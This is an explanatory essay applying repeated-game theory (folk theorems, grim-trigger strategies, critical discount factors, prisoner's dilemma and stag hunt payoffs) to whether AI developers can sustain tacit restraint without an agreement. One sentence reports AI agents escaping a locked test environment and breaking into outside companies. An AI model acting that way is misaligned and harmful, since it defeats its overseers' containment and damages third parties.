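# When can repeated competition sustain mutual restraint among AI developers without an agreement?

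## What would it mean for AI rivals to hold back without an agreement?

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) compete in rounds. One company releases a stronger model, its rivals follow with theirs, and by then work on the next generation is under way. Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Its best-known results on repeated competition, the folk theorems, give conditions under which rivals who would compete as hard as they can in a single encounter can hold back because they expect to meet again. Economists have long used this idea to explain how a few firms can keep prices high without discussing them. For AI, the question is whether companies or states could each develop more slowly than they are able to, without a contract or treaty, because each expects the others to resume racing if it speeds up.

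In Davos in January 2026, the heads of two leading AI developers said publicly that they would like to go slower. Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if the other big AI companies were willing to pause too. He replied, "I think so", according to New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026). Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help* reports that the question also supposed every country would join. On a stage he shared with Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, Hassabis said that a slightly slower pace might be good but "would require some coordination". Amodei thought that AI might surpass people at everything within one or two years, while Hassabis thought five to ten. Amodei said he preferred the longer timeline, but that Anthropic could not simply slow down because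 geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace and it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement" with them.

Accounts of the session disagree about who said that more time "would be better for the world". Transformer and Digital Watch's *The Day After AGI* (2026) credit Amodei, while the World Economic Forum's transcript, which speech-recognition software produced, and Gee (2026), in *Letters #314/315*, credit Hassabis. The discrepancy matters little, since Amodei stated the same preference elsewhere in the session. It matters more whom Amodei's doubt concerned. The economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, quote it at the start of a model of two competing firms, but in the transcript Amodei was talking about rival states, above all China. He said that if the United States stopped selling advanced chips to China, the remaining contest would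 be between him and Hassabis, and he was "very confident" that the two of them could work that out, though he did not say how. If no outside body polices the rivals, they would have to enforce a slowdown on one another.

### Restraint that rests on expected reactions

Tacit restraint means that rivals each develop AI more slowly than they could because of how they expect the others to react if they speed up. Racing means developing at full speed, while pacing means limiting frontier capability, the abilities of the most advanced systems, to what safety work can support. A company can pace alone, but tacit restraint requires at least two companies whose paces depend on each other.

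Tacit restraint differs from a treaty, regulation or a cartel because it has no signed terms and no authority behind it, and the rivals need never have discussed it. In a treaty, governments write down and sign the terms. The Tribune's *Direction is correct* reported that Bernie Sanders, a US senator, called for one in September 2026, urging Presidents Trump and Xi to negotiate a pause on advanced AI. Under regulation, a public authority sets the limit and penalises whoever exceeds it. DeepMind's Hassabis proposed a step towards this in July 2026, with a US standards body that would see new models 30 days before launch. Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI government oversight* explained that the frontier laboratories could coordinate a slowdown if major risks came to light. In a cartel, firms agree among themselves how much each will produce, usually in breach of competition law.

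The difference between tacit restraint and an agreement is less sharp in practice. No court will enforce a cartel's quotas, and no world police force could compel a great power to honour a pause. An agreement does make clearer what counts as a breach, and it may provide for inspections, but cartels and treaties still depend on what each member expects the others to do if it cheats. The conditions for tacit restraint therefore matter even to someone who thinks only a treaty will work.

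Public statements also blur the line between restraint with and without an agreement. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace of development within a nine-hour period on 12 September 2026. Such statements communicate support for restraint without forming an agreement, and they do not by themselves slow development.

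A company may also stop for reasons unrelated to its rivals' reactions. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its own AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and broken into at least two outside companies. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident forced OpenAI to pause model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. A developer with no competitors might have done the same. Anthropic's promise in September to give outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access to its systems was also unilateral. Amodei's announcement, as quoted in The Tribune, attached no condition about what other companies did.

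Whether a company is showing tacit restraint depends on what it would do if a rival sped up, which makes such restraint hard to recognise from outside. A company that is going slowly may be waiting on its rivals, worried about its own systems, or short of chips, and its release dates will look much the same in each case.

### What rivals could hold back, and who they are

Developers could slow down by limiting training runs, the large computations that produce a new model. They could also limit automated research, in which existing AI systems write the code and run the experiments used to develop their successors, or limit deployment, which means releasing a model to customers or using it inside the company.

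These limits restrain different activities. A company that delays a release can keep building and using unreleased models, so delaying releases may not slow the race. A cap on training runs would not restrict automated research, where Amodei told the Davos audience he expected the largest acceleration. He said that models good at coding and AI research help produce the next generation, which does the same work faster, but that chip manufacture and training time limit the speed of this cycle. Axios reported that by June 2026 Anthropic was saying its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's internal code.

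Which activity AI developers should limit depends on which activity creates the danger. Fudenberg and Koh assume that the risk comes from developing the technology, not from using it. In their model, a firm that stops developing adds no further risk and keeps earning from what it has already built. If the danger came from use, such as criminals using a model already on sale, halting training would not remove it.

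The players may be companies or states. Fudenberg and Koh write about two firms and note that the model may also fit the competition between the United States and China. Competition between countries can also affect competition between companies. Two American companies might trust each other to slow down but keep going because of a Chinese developer, which is roughly the position Amodei described. Governments reason in the same way. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes a US Treasury speaker: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." The speaker assumes, without evidence, that China's conduct does not depend on America's. If that is right, tacit restraint between the two is impossible, since neither side's pace would influence the other's. But the argument fails if China would slow down in response to an American slowdown.

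### One round of the competition

Game theorists begin with a stage game, the single round that the players then repeat. Suppose that two developers, A and B, each choose for one period whether to restrain themselves or to race. Four letters stand for what a player can earn in that period:

- T, the temptation, goes to a player who races while the other holds back.
- R, the reward, goes to each when both hold back.
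- P, the punishment, goes to each when both race.
- S, the "sucker's payoff", goes to a player who holds back while the other races.

The running example sets T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. The units are arbitrary, and the payoffs represent everything a developer cares about, including profit, position and its own exposure to accidents.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
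| A races | A gets 5, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices from which no player can gain by changing its own choice alone. The table has only one, in which both developers race. If B restrains, A earns 5 by racing and 3 by restraining; if B races, A earns 1 by racing and 0 by restraining. A does better by racing in either case, and so does B. Each therefore earns 1, although each would have earned 3 if both had held back. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and both Transformer and Axios call the AI companies' position by that name. The employees who signed the "Pacing the Frontier" petition in 2026 described the bottom-left and top-right cells when they wrote that no laboratory could risk slowing down alone.

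The January statements fit this table but do not establish it. Someone who would welcome a pause that everybody joined prefers R to P, but would keep to the pause once the others had stopped only if R also exceeds T. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, that depends on how dangerous the technology has become. While the risk is low relative to the profit from going further, a firm wants to continue whatever its rival does, as in the table. Once the risk is high enough, it wants to stop if and only if its rival stops.

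Lowering T from 5 to 2 reproduces the second case. Restraint is then the best reply to restraint (3 against 2), and racing is still the best reply to racing (1 against 0), so there are two equilibria. Each side will hold back without being threatened if it is confident that the other will too. The running example keeps T at 5, which is the harder case because each side would cheat if cheating had no consequences.

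In that harder case, declarations in favour of a slowdown carry little information. B's restraint is worth 3 units to A if A also holds back (3 instead of 0) and 4 units if A races (5 instead of 1). A therefore wants B to believe in a slowdown whether or not A plans to hold back. Hassabis and Amodei may well have been sincere, but a chief executive who planned to race would have had reason to say the same things.

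### What repetition changes

If A and B play this round repeatedly, with no last round known in advance, each can base its current choice on what the other did before. Under a trigger strategy, a developer holds back until it observes a breach, then punishes it. Under the grim trigger, the punishment lasts forever. If both developers follow the grim trigger, one that breaches earns 5 instead of 3 in that period, a gain of 2. In every later period, both race and it earns 1 instead of 3, a loss of 2 each time.

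Whether a player gains overall from the breach depends on how much later periods count. The discount factor is the weight, between 0 and 1, that a player gives to next period's payoff relative to this period's. With a discount factor of 0.9, a payoff of 3 next period is worth 2.7 today, and the same payoff a period later is worth 2.43. With a factor of 0.1, those values drop to 0.3 and 0.03, so players have little reason to hold back for the sake of later payoffs. The factor falls below 1 partly because people prefer to have things sooner and partly because the competition may end before the next round.

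A threat deters only if the other side believes it. Suppose A announces that if B ever races, A will publish the parameters of its best model for anyone to copy. Doing so would wipe out both companies' advantage and leave each with −2 per period from then on. If B believed the announcement, it would hold back, and A would never have to act. But if B races anyway, A can either race too and earn at least 1 per period or carry out its threat and earn −2, so it will race. B can work this out beforehand and therefore has no reason to fear the announcement.

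Nash equilibrium does not rule out such threats, because a player never has to carry out a threat that nobody tests. Game theorists therefore use a stricter standard, subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which no player gains by departing from its strategy after any history, including histories that would not occur if everyone followed their strategies. A's threat to publish fails this test, but the threat in the grim trigger passes. Once each developer expects the other to race forever, racing earns 1 and holding back earns 0, so each is willing to carry out its threat.

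Repetition makes restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it. If both developers race in every round whatever has happened before, neither can gain by holding back alone. Permanent racing is therefore also a subgame-perfect equilibrium, so rivals who could sustain restraint may never begin it.

Whether rivals could sustain restraint depends on how patient they are, how quickly they notice a breach, whether the threat of punishment is believable, and whether the set of players is stable. A developer that is patient enough will not accept a loss of 2 units in every later period for a gain of 2 now. The discount factor measures this patience, and the lowest value at which restraint can be an equilibrium is called the critical discount factor. A cheat keeps gaining until the rival notices, so if that takes three periods, the cheat collects the extra 2 units three times before any punishment begins.

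Making punishment believable is less simple for AI than the table suggests, because a developer that resumes racing to punish a rival may raise the risk of a disaster that would harm the punisher as well. The set of players also has to be stable, because a threat only works on those with something to lose. A newcomer that earns nothing while the established developers hold back has nothing to lose if they resume racing. If the newcomer races and the established developers do not respond, they get S. If they do respond, their restraint towards one another may also end, even though none of them broke it.

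## Why does a one-shot model of the race rule restraint out?

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models a race in which each team decides only once how careful to be. Later writers on AI races often start from this model.

In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team draws a capability c at random, with every value between 0 and µ equally likely, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team receives 1 if it wins and its AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI works, where e is the level of enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's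 success as bad as a disaster. When µ is small, teams differ little in capability, so a weak team can overtake a strong one by dropping its precautions.

Suppose that no team knows any capability, even its own. All then choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Its payoff is s if it wins and s(1 − e) if it loses, a difference of se, so the higher chance of winning raises its expected payoff by εse/µ. The cut also lowers its expected payoff by ε/n, because it makes disaster more likely in the cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain equals the loss when s = µ/(en). Once µ reaches en, every team chooses total safety.

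If everyone knows all the capabilities, the strongest team wins, but its lead Δ over the runner-up limits its safety level s. To draw level, the runner-up would have to cut its own safety to s − Δ. Its expected payoff would then be s − Δ from winning and s(1 − e) from losing, so it has no reason to try as long as s is at most Δ/e. With e = 1 and a lead of 0.3, the highest safety level the leader can choose without giving the runner-up a reason to compete is 0.3, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster.

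The paper's formulas give these disaster risks when µ = 2:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Less enmity between teams lowers the risk, and more teams usually raise it. But adding teams can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal, because only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. In every case, the risk is lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own.

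### No reply to a rival's choice

Some of these teams are very cautious, but their caution is not tacit restraint, because it does not depend on how anyone would act later. In this model, each team chooses only once, without seeing the other teams' safety levels. It picks a safety level, or at most a rule that sets one for each set of capabilities it might learn about. A team cannot adopt the strategy "I will take precautions as long as you do", because it never gets the chance to see what the others chose and respond.

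Armstrong and colleagues describe teams gradually lowering their safety in response to one another, but only to explain how the teams might reach the equilibrium. Payoffs come once, at the end, so a team gains nothing from a period of joint caution and loses nothing when the period ends. In a footnote, Armstrong and colleagues mention a dynamic process as a possible refinement.

In one round of the running example (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0), racing gives a developer a higher payoff whatever its rival does, so restraint is never worthwhile, whatever the developer believes about the rival. Let q be the probability that developer A assigns to B's holding back. A expects 5q + 1(1 − q), or 1 + 4q, from racing and 3q from holding back, so racing is better by 1 + q. This gain is largest when A is certain that B will hold back. Randomising does not help either, because a player can always raise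 its expected payoff by shifting probability from restraint to racing. Joint racing is therefore the only equilibrium.

In a single round, A has two strategies, to restrain or to race. If there is a second round and A sees B's first choice before choosing again, A's plan must specify a first move and a reply to each of B's two possible moves, which makes eight plans. One of them is "restrain, then copy B". This plan still fails to sustain restraint if both know the second round is the last, because racing is then the better choice in that round whatever happened before. A can therefore make a conditional threat only if it can observe B's choice and choose again afterwards, and if there is no known final round.

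### Why knowledge of rivals can help or harm

In Armstrong and colleagues' 2016 model, knowing more about rivals raises the danger, while in repeated games observing rivals makes restraint possible. Both can be true because the players learn different things. Teams in the 2016 model learn about capabilities, from which they can judge how much they could gain by cutting corners. In the running example, learning that a rival is close behind would change the payoffs, perhaps by raising T. Players in a repeated game learn about each other's conduct, which leaves the payoffs unchanged and lets each player base its next choice on the other's last one.

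When a company publishes test results for a new model, its rivals often learn both how capable the model is and whether the company has been going slowly. An inspector could instead confirm that the company had kept to a training limit without revealing how good its models were. Rivals would then have evidence of restraint, with less of the information about capability that feeds the race. Armstrong and colleagues saw part of this difficulty. They suggested that teams might sometimes do better to keep their knowledge private, but added that such secrecy can interfere with building trust and make agreements harder to reach.

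### Newer models of the choice to race

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) simplify the choice further in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, written for RAND, an American research organisation. In their model, two countries compete to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. Each country chooses a baseline or an accelerated pace. The first to build AGI receives a payoff of V, and the other receives a smaller payoff, v. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the other has a lower chance, x. If either accelerates, the added danger reduces both countries' payoffs by c.

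A country gains by accelerating against a cautious rival when (0.5 − x)(V − v) is greater than c. If V = 10, v = 2 and x = 0.25, this product is 2. With c = 1, a country gets 7 from accelerating alone, 6 from joint caution, 5 from joint acceleration and 3 from caution against an accelerating rival, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. With c = 3, these payoffs become 5, 6, 3 and 1, and a country that expects its rival to be cautious prefers to be cautious too.

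Joint acceleration remains an equilibrium however large the harm c is. If one country accelerates, both face the full harm, so the other avoids none of it by holding back. This assumes that a second accelerating country adds no danger, one of the assumptions that Abraham and colleagues say future work could change.

They also analyze a repeated version, in which each round passes without AGI with probability p and the countries collect interim returns until it arrives. Suppose that c = 1, the running example's payoffs are the interim returns, and both countries follow the grim trigger. By their formula, restraint is then worthwhile if p is above one half, although the same countries would race if they chose only once. They add that punishment works only if countries can detect a breach.

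Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race*, ask when halting work on superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds people in virtually every economically relevant domain, is in a state's own interest. In their model, two states each choose to pause or race, and a racing state that wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. When the states are equally capable, the winner takes all and there is fairly little uncertainty about the technology, both race if the harm from a catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times the value of a safe victory. If the harm is more than about 8.9 times that value, each pauses whatever the other does. Between these cut-offs, each does what it expects the other to do. If the loser keeps 30% of the value of winning, the cut-offs fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. When one state is well ahead, another possible outcome is that the leader pauses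 while the laggard races to catch up.

Roussel and colleagues argue that states are coming to expect greater harm from a catastrophe, and cite polls, expert statements and new government institutes. This evidence shows that concern has grown, but not where any government's estimate of the harm lies relative to the cut-offs. The researchers also list the one-shot assumption as a limitation. In the model, a state that has paused cannot start again, so a moratorium never breaks down and neither state can deter the other by threatening to resume.

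In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), each firm divides scarce resources between speed and safety. Splitting the same resources among more firms increases total speed and the probability that AGI, once built, leads to disaster. Above a critical number of firms, they race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda told her school, UChicago Harris (2026), that firms race because they would suffer from a catastrophe whether or not they took part, so they may as well try to win. The effect of adding competitors depends on the model, however. In Polborn's earlier model (2025), having at least two competitors creates the danger, but adding more makes everyone less reckless.

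Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that if a firm can convincingly commit to a slower, safer pace, its competitors should slow down too. This is closer to tacit restraint, since one firm's pace affects another's. But the firm must be able to bind itself, whereas under tacit restraint every firm stays free to speed up and holds back because of how its rivals would respond.

### When the danger alone is enough

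These models support a reply to the claim that restraint needs repetition. If disaster is likely enough or bad enough, a developer may want to stop as soon as its rival does, with no threat of punishment. Whether that is so depends on the order of the four payoffs:

| Game | Order of payoffs | Example (T, R, P, S) | Equilibria in one round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | T > R > P > S | 5, 3, 1, 0 | Both race |
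| Stag Hunt | R > T > P > S | 2, 3, 1, 0 | Both restrain, or both race |
| Deadlock | T > P > R > S | 5, 1, 3, 0 | Both race |

The Stag Hunt is named after hunters who can catch a stag only together, while each can catch a rabbit alone. The running example becomes a Stag Hunt when T drops to 2. Restraint is then possible without repetition if each side is confident the other will hold back, though repeated contact may help build that confidence.

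Restraint in the Prisoner's Dilemma does require repetition or an outside authority. Both sides prefer joint restraint to joint racing, so losing joint restraint can serve as a punishment. In Deadlock, both prefer joint racing, and repetition cannot help. A developer with the payoffs in the table can guarantee itself at least 3 per round by always racing, so no threat could make it accept the 1 it would get from joint restraint. Someone who thinks that AI is safe and its benefits are urgent may see the race as a Deadlock.

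The essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* distinguishes a Prisoner's Dilemma from a Stag Hunt by whether a developer gains from building when nobody else does. Let W be the value of winning, D the harm from a disaster and q the probability that the winner loses control of its AI. If nobody builds, everyone gets 0. Building alone yields (1 − q)W − qD, which is negative once q is above W/(W + D). If a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10%. The harm from losing to a rival does not appear in this comparison, so a greater fear of losing cannot turn a Stag Hunt into a Prisoner's Dilemma, though it does make holding back riskier for a developer that is unsure of its rival. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also disputes the Prisoner's Dilemma account, arguing in part that racing makes opponents more likely to race.

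The reply holds if the developers agree that the danger is high, but it fails if one of them is more optimistic. Suppose W = 1, D = 9 and, as the essay assumes, losing to a rival is as bad as winning is good. A puts the risk at 20% and B at 5%. B expects 0.5 from building alone, so it builds even if A stops. Knowing this, A expects −1.8 from racing and −2.6 from holding back, so it races too. B's optimism is therefore enough to make both race. Similarly, in Polborn's model, the most reckless player alone determines which levels of activity can be equilibria.

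A threat to race in return could still restrain B, because B prefers joint restraint (0) to joint racing (−0.45). The threat can work only if the race proceeds in steps that A can observe and answer. If B could reach superintelligence in a single step, A's reply would come too late.

### Many rounds without foresight

Adding rounds is not enough to sustain restraint if the decisive prize goes to whoever gets ahead early. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race with many development rounds. Safe players give up some of their payoff to take precautions. Unsafe players skip the precautions and move faster by a factor s, but with probability p they lose everything they have gained. Some players are always safe, some are always unsafe, and conditional players start safe and then copy their opponent's previous move.

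Han and colleagues use evolutionary game theory, in which players in a population compare payoffs and tend to copy whoever is doing better. When the final prize is close and far outweighs the payoff from each round, this imitation favours safety only if p is above 1 − 1/(3s). Yet players do better if all are safe than if all are unsafe whenever p is above 1 − 1/s. With s = 1.5, these thresholds are 0.78 and 0.33. Between them, the population settles on unsafe development even though everyone would do better if all were safe.

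With s = 1.5, the race is a Deadlock when p is below 0.33, a Prisoner's Dilemma between 0.33 and 0.67, and a Stag Hunt above 0.67. Between 0.67 and 0.78, players who planned ahead and trusted one another could therefore keep to joint safety, but players who imitate others drift away from it. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) studies a related game with different payoffs, in which joint safety becomes an equilibrium at a disaster probability of about 0.515.

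Adding the conditional players does not change these results when the prize is close. A conditional player discovers its rival's unsafe conduct after one round and speeds up too, but it is already behind and never catches up. The unsafe player still takes the whole prize, so the retaliation reduces only the small amounts that player earns during the race.

Retaliation has an effect when the prize is far off and each round's earnings matter more. If outside detection of unsafe work is weak, conditional players compete successfully against unsafe ones over a wider range of disaster probabilities than always-safe players do. Even so, no player holds back because it foresees retaliation. Unsafe players become rare only after they have done badly and others have stopped copying them. A company can instead weigh the immediate gain from abandoning restraint against the later loss before it acts,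 so its choice depends on how much it cares about later rounds.

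## What does the folk theorem say, and how patient must rivals be?

The mathematician John Nash pointed out in private correspondence that patient players can cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma if they repeat it endlessly, but that repeating it a fixed number of times does not help. Merrill Flood quoted this correspondence in 1952, according to *A Continuous Dilemma* (Friedman and Oprea, 2012). Game theorists call the general result the folk theorem because they knew it before anyone published it.

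"Folk theorem" now refers to a family of theorems, which all formalise the idea that an endlessly repeated game has many equilibrium outcomes. Rasmusen (1992) notes that they define "many", "outcome" and "equilibrium" differently. The economist James Friedman published the simplest version in 1971, and it gives a figure for how patient rivals must be.

### The grim-trigger condition

Friedman (1971), in *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames*, studied firms that compete in every period and know they will play similar games against the same rivals later. His theorem starts from a Nash equilibrium of the stage game, which in the running example is joint racing at 1 each. If the players are patient enough, any achievable outcome that gives all of them more than this, such as joint restraint at 3 each, can be sustained in an equilibrium of the repeated game. The players sustain it with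 the grim trigger, using the stage-game equilibrium as the punishment.

Friedman claimed only that these strategies form a Nash equilibrium. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) point out in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* that the strategies are also subgame-perfect, so the threat of permanent racing is believable.

To find how patient "patient enough" is, write δ for the discount factor. A developer that keeps to restraint earns R now, δR in today's terms next period, δ²R the period after that, and so on, which adds up to R/(1 − δ). A developer that breaches earns T now and P in every later period. Restraint is worthwhile if

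R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) turns these totals into averages per period:

R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP.

Solving for δ gives

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

The numerator is the immediate gain from a breach. With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the critical discount factor is 2/4, or 0.5. At δ = 0.9, restraint is worth 30 and a breach 14. At δ = 0.4, restraint is worth 5 and a breach about 5.7, so the developer breaches. Delaying the breach does not change the result, because the developer faces the same comparison in every period. A harsher punishment would not help in this game either, because a developer can always secure 1 per period by racing. How hard a factor of 0.5 is to meet depends on how long a period lasts and how heavily real companies and governments discount the future.

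If T rises to 9, the critical factor rises to 6/8, or 0.75. T could rise if a short lead became more valuable, for example because AI systems did most of the research on their successors and a developer that got ahead could stay ahead. The two rivals might then abandon a restraint they had kept up for years, even though neither had become less patient.

If P falls to −5, as it might if joint racing carried a serious risk of disaster, the critical factor falls to 2/10, or 0.2. Fear of joint racing would then restrain even quite impatient developers. This figure assumes that S falls as well. If S stayed at 0, a developer facing a racing rival would do better to hold back (0) than to race (−5), so the threat of permanent joint racing would not be believable. If a disaster would also hit the developer that held back, S might fall to −6. Racing would then still be the best reply to racing, and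 0.2 would be correct.

### A punishment that ends

The grim trigger never forgives, but most rivals do not need a punishment that long. Suppose that after a breach both developers race for k periods and then return to restraint. The breach still gains T − R at once, but it costs R − P in only k later periods. The punishment is long enough if

(R − P)(δ + δ² + … + δᵏ) ≥ T − R.

In the running example both differences are 2. At δ = 0.9, one period of racing reduces the cheater's discounted payoff by 2 × 0.9 = 1.8, which is less than the 2 it gained. A second period reduces it by another 2 × 0.81 = 1.62, for a total of 3.42, so the shortest punishment that deters cheating is two periods. If punishment lasted one period, a developer that cheated every time restraint resumed would earn 5, 1, 5, 1 and so on. Its discounted average would be about 3.1, which is more than the 3 from restraint. If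 punishment lasted two periods, the average would be about 2.5.

| Payoffs | Critical discount factor | Shortest punishment at δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| T = 5, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0 | 0.5 | 2 periods |
| T = 9, the rest unchanged | 0.75 | 4 periods |
| P = −5 and S = −6, the rest unchanged | 0.2 | 1 period |

Less patient rivals need longer punishments. With the original payoffs, a discount factor of 0.6 requires three periods of racing, and a factor of exactly 0.5 requires permanent racing.

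A short punishment is useful if a developer might breach by accident, because under the grim trigger a single accident would end restraint for good. But the calculation assumes that the developers return to the same game they left, which is doubtful for AI because the models they built while racing would still exist.

### Which outcomes patient rivals can sustain

Friedman's theorem covers only outcomes that everyone prefers to some stage-game equilibrium. Fudenberg and Maskin proved more broadly that, for two players, any feasible and individually rational payoffs can be the average payoffs of a subgame-perfect equilibrium if δ is close enough to 1.

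Payoffs are feasible if the players can achieve them on average by mixing the stage game's outcomes over time. In the running example, the developers can each get 3 if both hold back, or about 2.5 if they take turns racing. They cannot both average 4, because the payoffs in each cell of the table add up to at most 6.

Payoffs are individually rational if each player gets more than its minmax payoff, the lowest that its rivals can force on it when it replies as well as it can. A's best reply is always to race, which gets it 5 if B restrains and 1 if B races, so A's minmax payoff is 1. No equilibrium can give A an average below 1, because A could do better by racing in every period.

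Joint racing also gives each developer a payoff of 1, so in the running example the 1986 theorem covers no more than Friedman's. The two theorems differ once developers can hurt each other more than they would by racing. Suppose each can also give its newest model away for a period, which leaves the rival with −2 whatever the rival does and the giver with −3. The minmax payoff is now −2. Giving a model away is never the best choice in a single round, so it cannot serve as a threat in Friedman's method.

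In Fudenberg and Maskin's method, both players respond to a breach by inflicting the minmax punishment on each other for a set number of periods, then return to the original outcome. If either refuses to take part, the punishment starts again. Suppose the punishment lasts one period. A developer that refuses gets −2 instead of −3 now, but −3 instead of 3 next period. At δ = 0.9 it would gain 1 and lose 5.4 after discounting, so it takes part. A developer considering a breach would gain 2 now and lose 6 next period, so restraint becomes possible once δ reaches one third.

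The restart solves a problem in earlier proofs, which assumed that players do not discount future payoffs. Those proofs deterred players from skipping a punishment by threatening to punish them in turn. In Fudenberg and Maskin's example, the punisher gets −2 per period while its victim gets 0, so each new punishment has to be more severe than the last. But lengthening a punishment adds little once players heavily discount the later periods. Even with the restart, Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, object that players who can renegotiate after a breach may call off a punishment that hurts the punisher too.

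### Three or more developers

For three or more players, Fudenberg and Maskin add a condition called full dimensionality. With three players, each outcome is a point in three-dimensional space, with one player's payoff along each axis. The feasible points must fill a volume, not just a plane or a line, so that one player's payoff can vary independently of the others'. This matters because punishing A may also lower the payoffs of B and C, who will then carry out the punishment only if they expect a reward that A does not share.

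Without the condition, the theorem can fail. In Fudenberg and Maskin's counterexample, three players always receive the same payoff as each other. Any two of them could hold the third to 0, but no subgame-perfect equilibrium gives an average below one quarter, because the punishers would suffer as much as the player they punish. Abreu, Dutta and Smith (1994) later showed in *The Folk Theorem for Repeated Games* that a weaker condition is enough. No two players may have equivalent payoffs, meaning that they rank every gamble over outcomes the same way.

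Two AI companies would violate this condition if they cared only about whether a disaster happened, but not if they also wanted to beat each other. Simple restraint among several developers does not depend on the condition, because Friedman's theorem applies to any number of players if joint racing is a stage-game equilibrium and everyone prefers joint restraint.

### Unequal rivals

Developers with different payoffs have different critical discount factors, and joint restraint requires each developer to be patient enough. Suppose A has the payoffs of the running example, while B is close to a breakthrough and has a temptation of 9. A needs a discount factor of at least 0.5, and B needs at least 0.75. If both have a factor of 0.7, A would be willing to keep to restraint but B would not. A can work this out, so it races too, even though it is patient enough itself.

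The developer with the most to gain from a breach is not necessarily the one with the largest T, because the gain must be weighed against the later loss. A company that expects to do well in an open race expects to lose little if one starts. If its P is 2.5 and its other payoffs match the running example, it needs a discount factor of at least 0.8.

Rivals can sometimes overcome such differences by holding back unequally. At δ = 0.7, B will keep to restraint if it earns at least 3.4 per period from doing so, and A if it earns at least 2.2. Suppose they can divide the 6 units that joint restraint produces, perhaps by letting B develop slightly faster, without changing what either would get from a breach or from joint racing. B could then take 3.4 and leave A with 2.6. At δ = 0.6, B needs 4.2 and A needs 2.6. These add up to more than 6, so no division works. Even when a workable division exists,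 rivals without an agreement may struggle to find it, because A could easily mistake B's extra speed for a breach.

### Restraint is one equilibrium among many

Permanent racing remains an equilibrium no matter how patient the rivals are. Friedman and Oprea write that patient players can "just as easily" sustain permanent defection as cooperation.

Many equilibria lie between these two. At δ = 0.9, the grim trigger can sustain an arrangement in which A races every second period while B always holds back. A averages about 4 and B about 1.5. B is exploited but still prefers this to permanent racing, which would give it 1. A dominant company could in theory race half the time while its smaller rival kept holding back.

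The rivals could also take turns to race. In the running example this requires a discount factor of only 0.25, because the developer that holds back gives up 1 unit now and expects 5 next period. Rivals too impatient for joint restraint could therefore still alternate. If T is 9, taking turns gives each of them about 4.5 per period on average, more than the 3 from holding back together. In Fudenberg and Maskin's version of the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, defecting in every period is the only equilibrium when the discount factor is below one half, and many others appear at once when it reaches one half.

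The folk theorem therefore shows that patient rivals could restrain themselves, but it does not predict that they will. If two AI companies had high discount factors, ten years of racing and ten years of restraint would both be consistent with the theorem. We need evidence from experiments and history to learn which equilibrium people actually reach.

For each outcome it covers, the theorem guarantees only that some discount factor below 1 is high enough to sustain it, and that factor may be very close to 1. Suppose the payoff from joint restraint were 1.1 per period, barely more than from joint racing. The formula then gives a critical factor of 3.9/4, or 0.975. Developers who saw only a small benefit in a slower pace would have to be extremely patient to keep to it, even though the theorem covers their case.

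### What the proofs assume

The main results assume that there is no known last round. Fudenberg and Maskin show that this assumption matters less if each player suspects that the other may not be calculating its interests. Suppose there is a small chance that B is a developer that holds back until somebody breaches and then races forever. If A breached early against such a rival, it would lose many periods of joint restraint. If A puts this chance at 5% and does not discount future payoffs, their method shows that restraint is worthwhile in the running example whenever at least 50 periods remain. If A puts the chance at 10%, 25 periods are enough.

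A developer might suspect this of a rival whose leaders seem sincerely committed to safety. But if each period is a generation of models, 50 periods is a very long competition. Fudenberg and Maskin also find that different assumptions about the unusual player's behavior can produce any of the outcomes possible in the endless game, so the problem of many equilibria returns.

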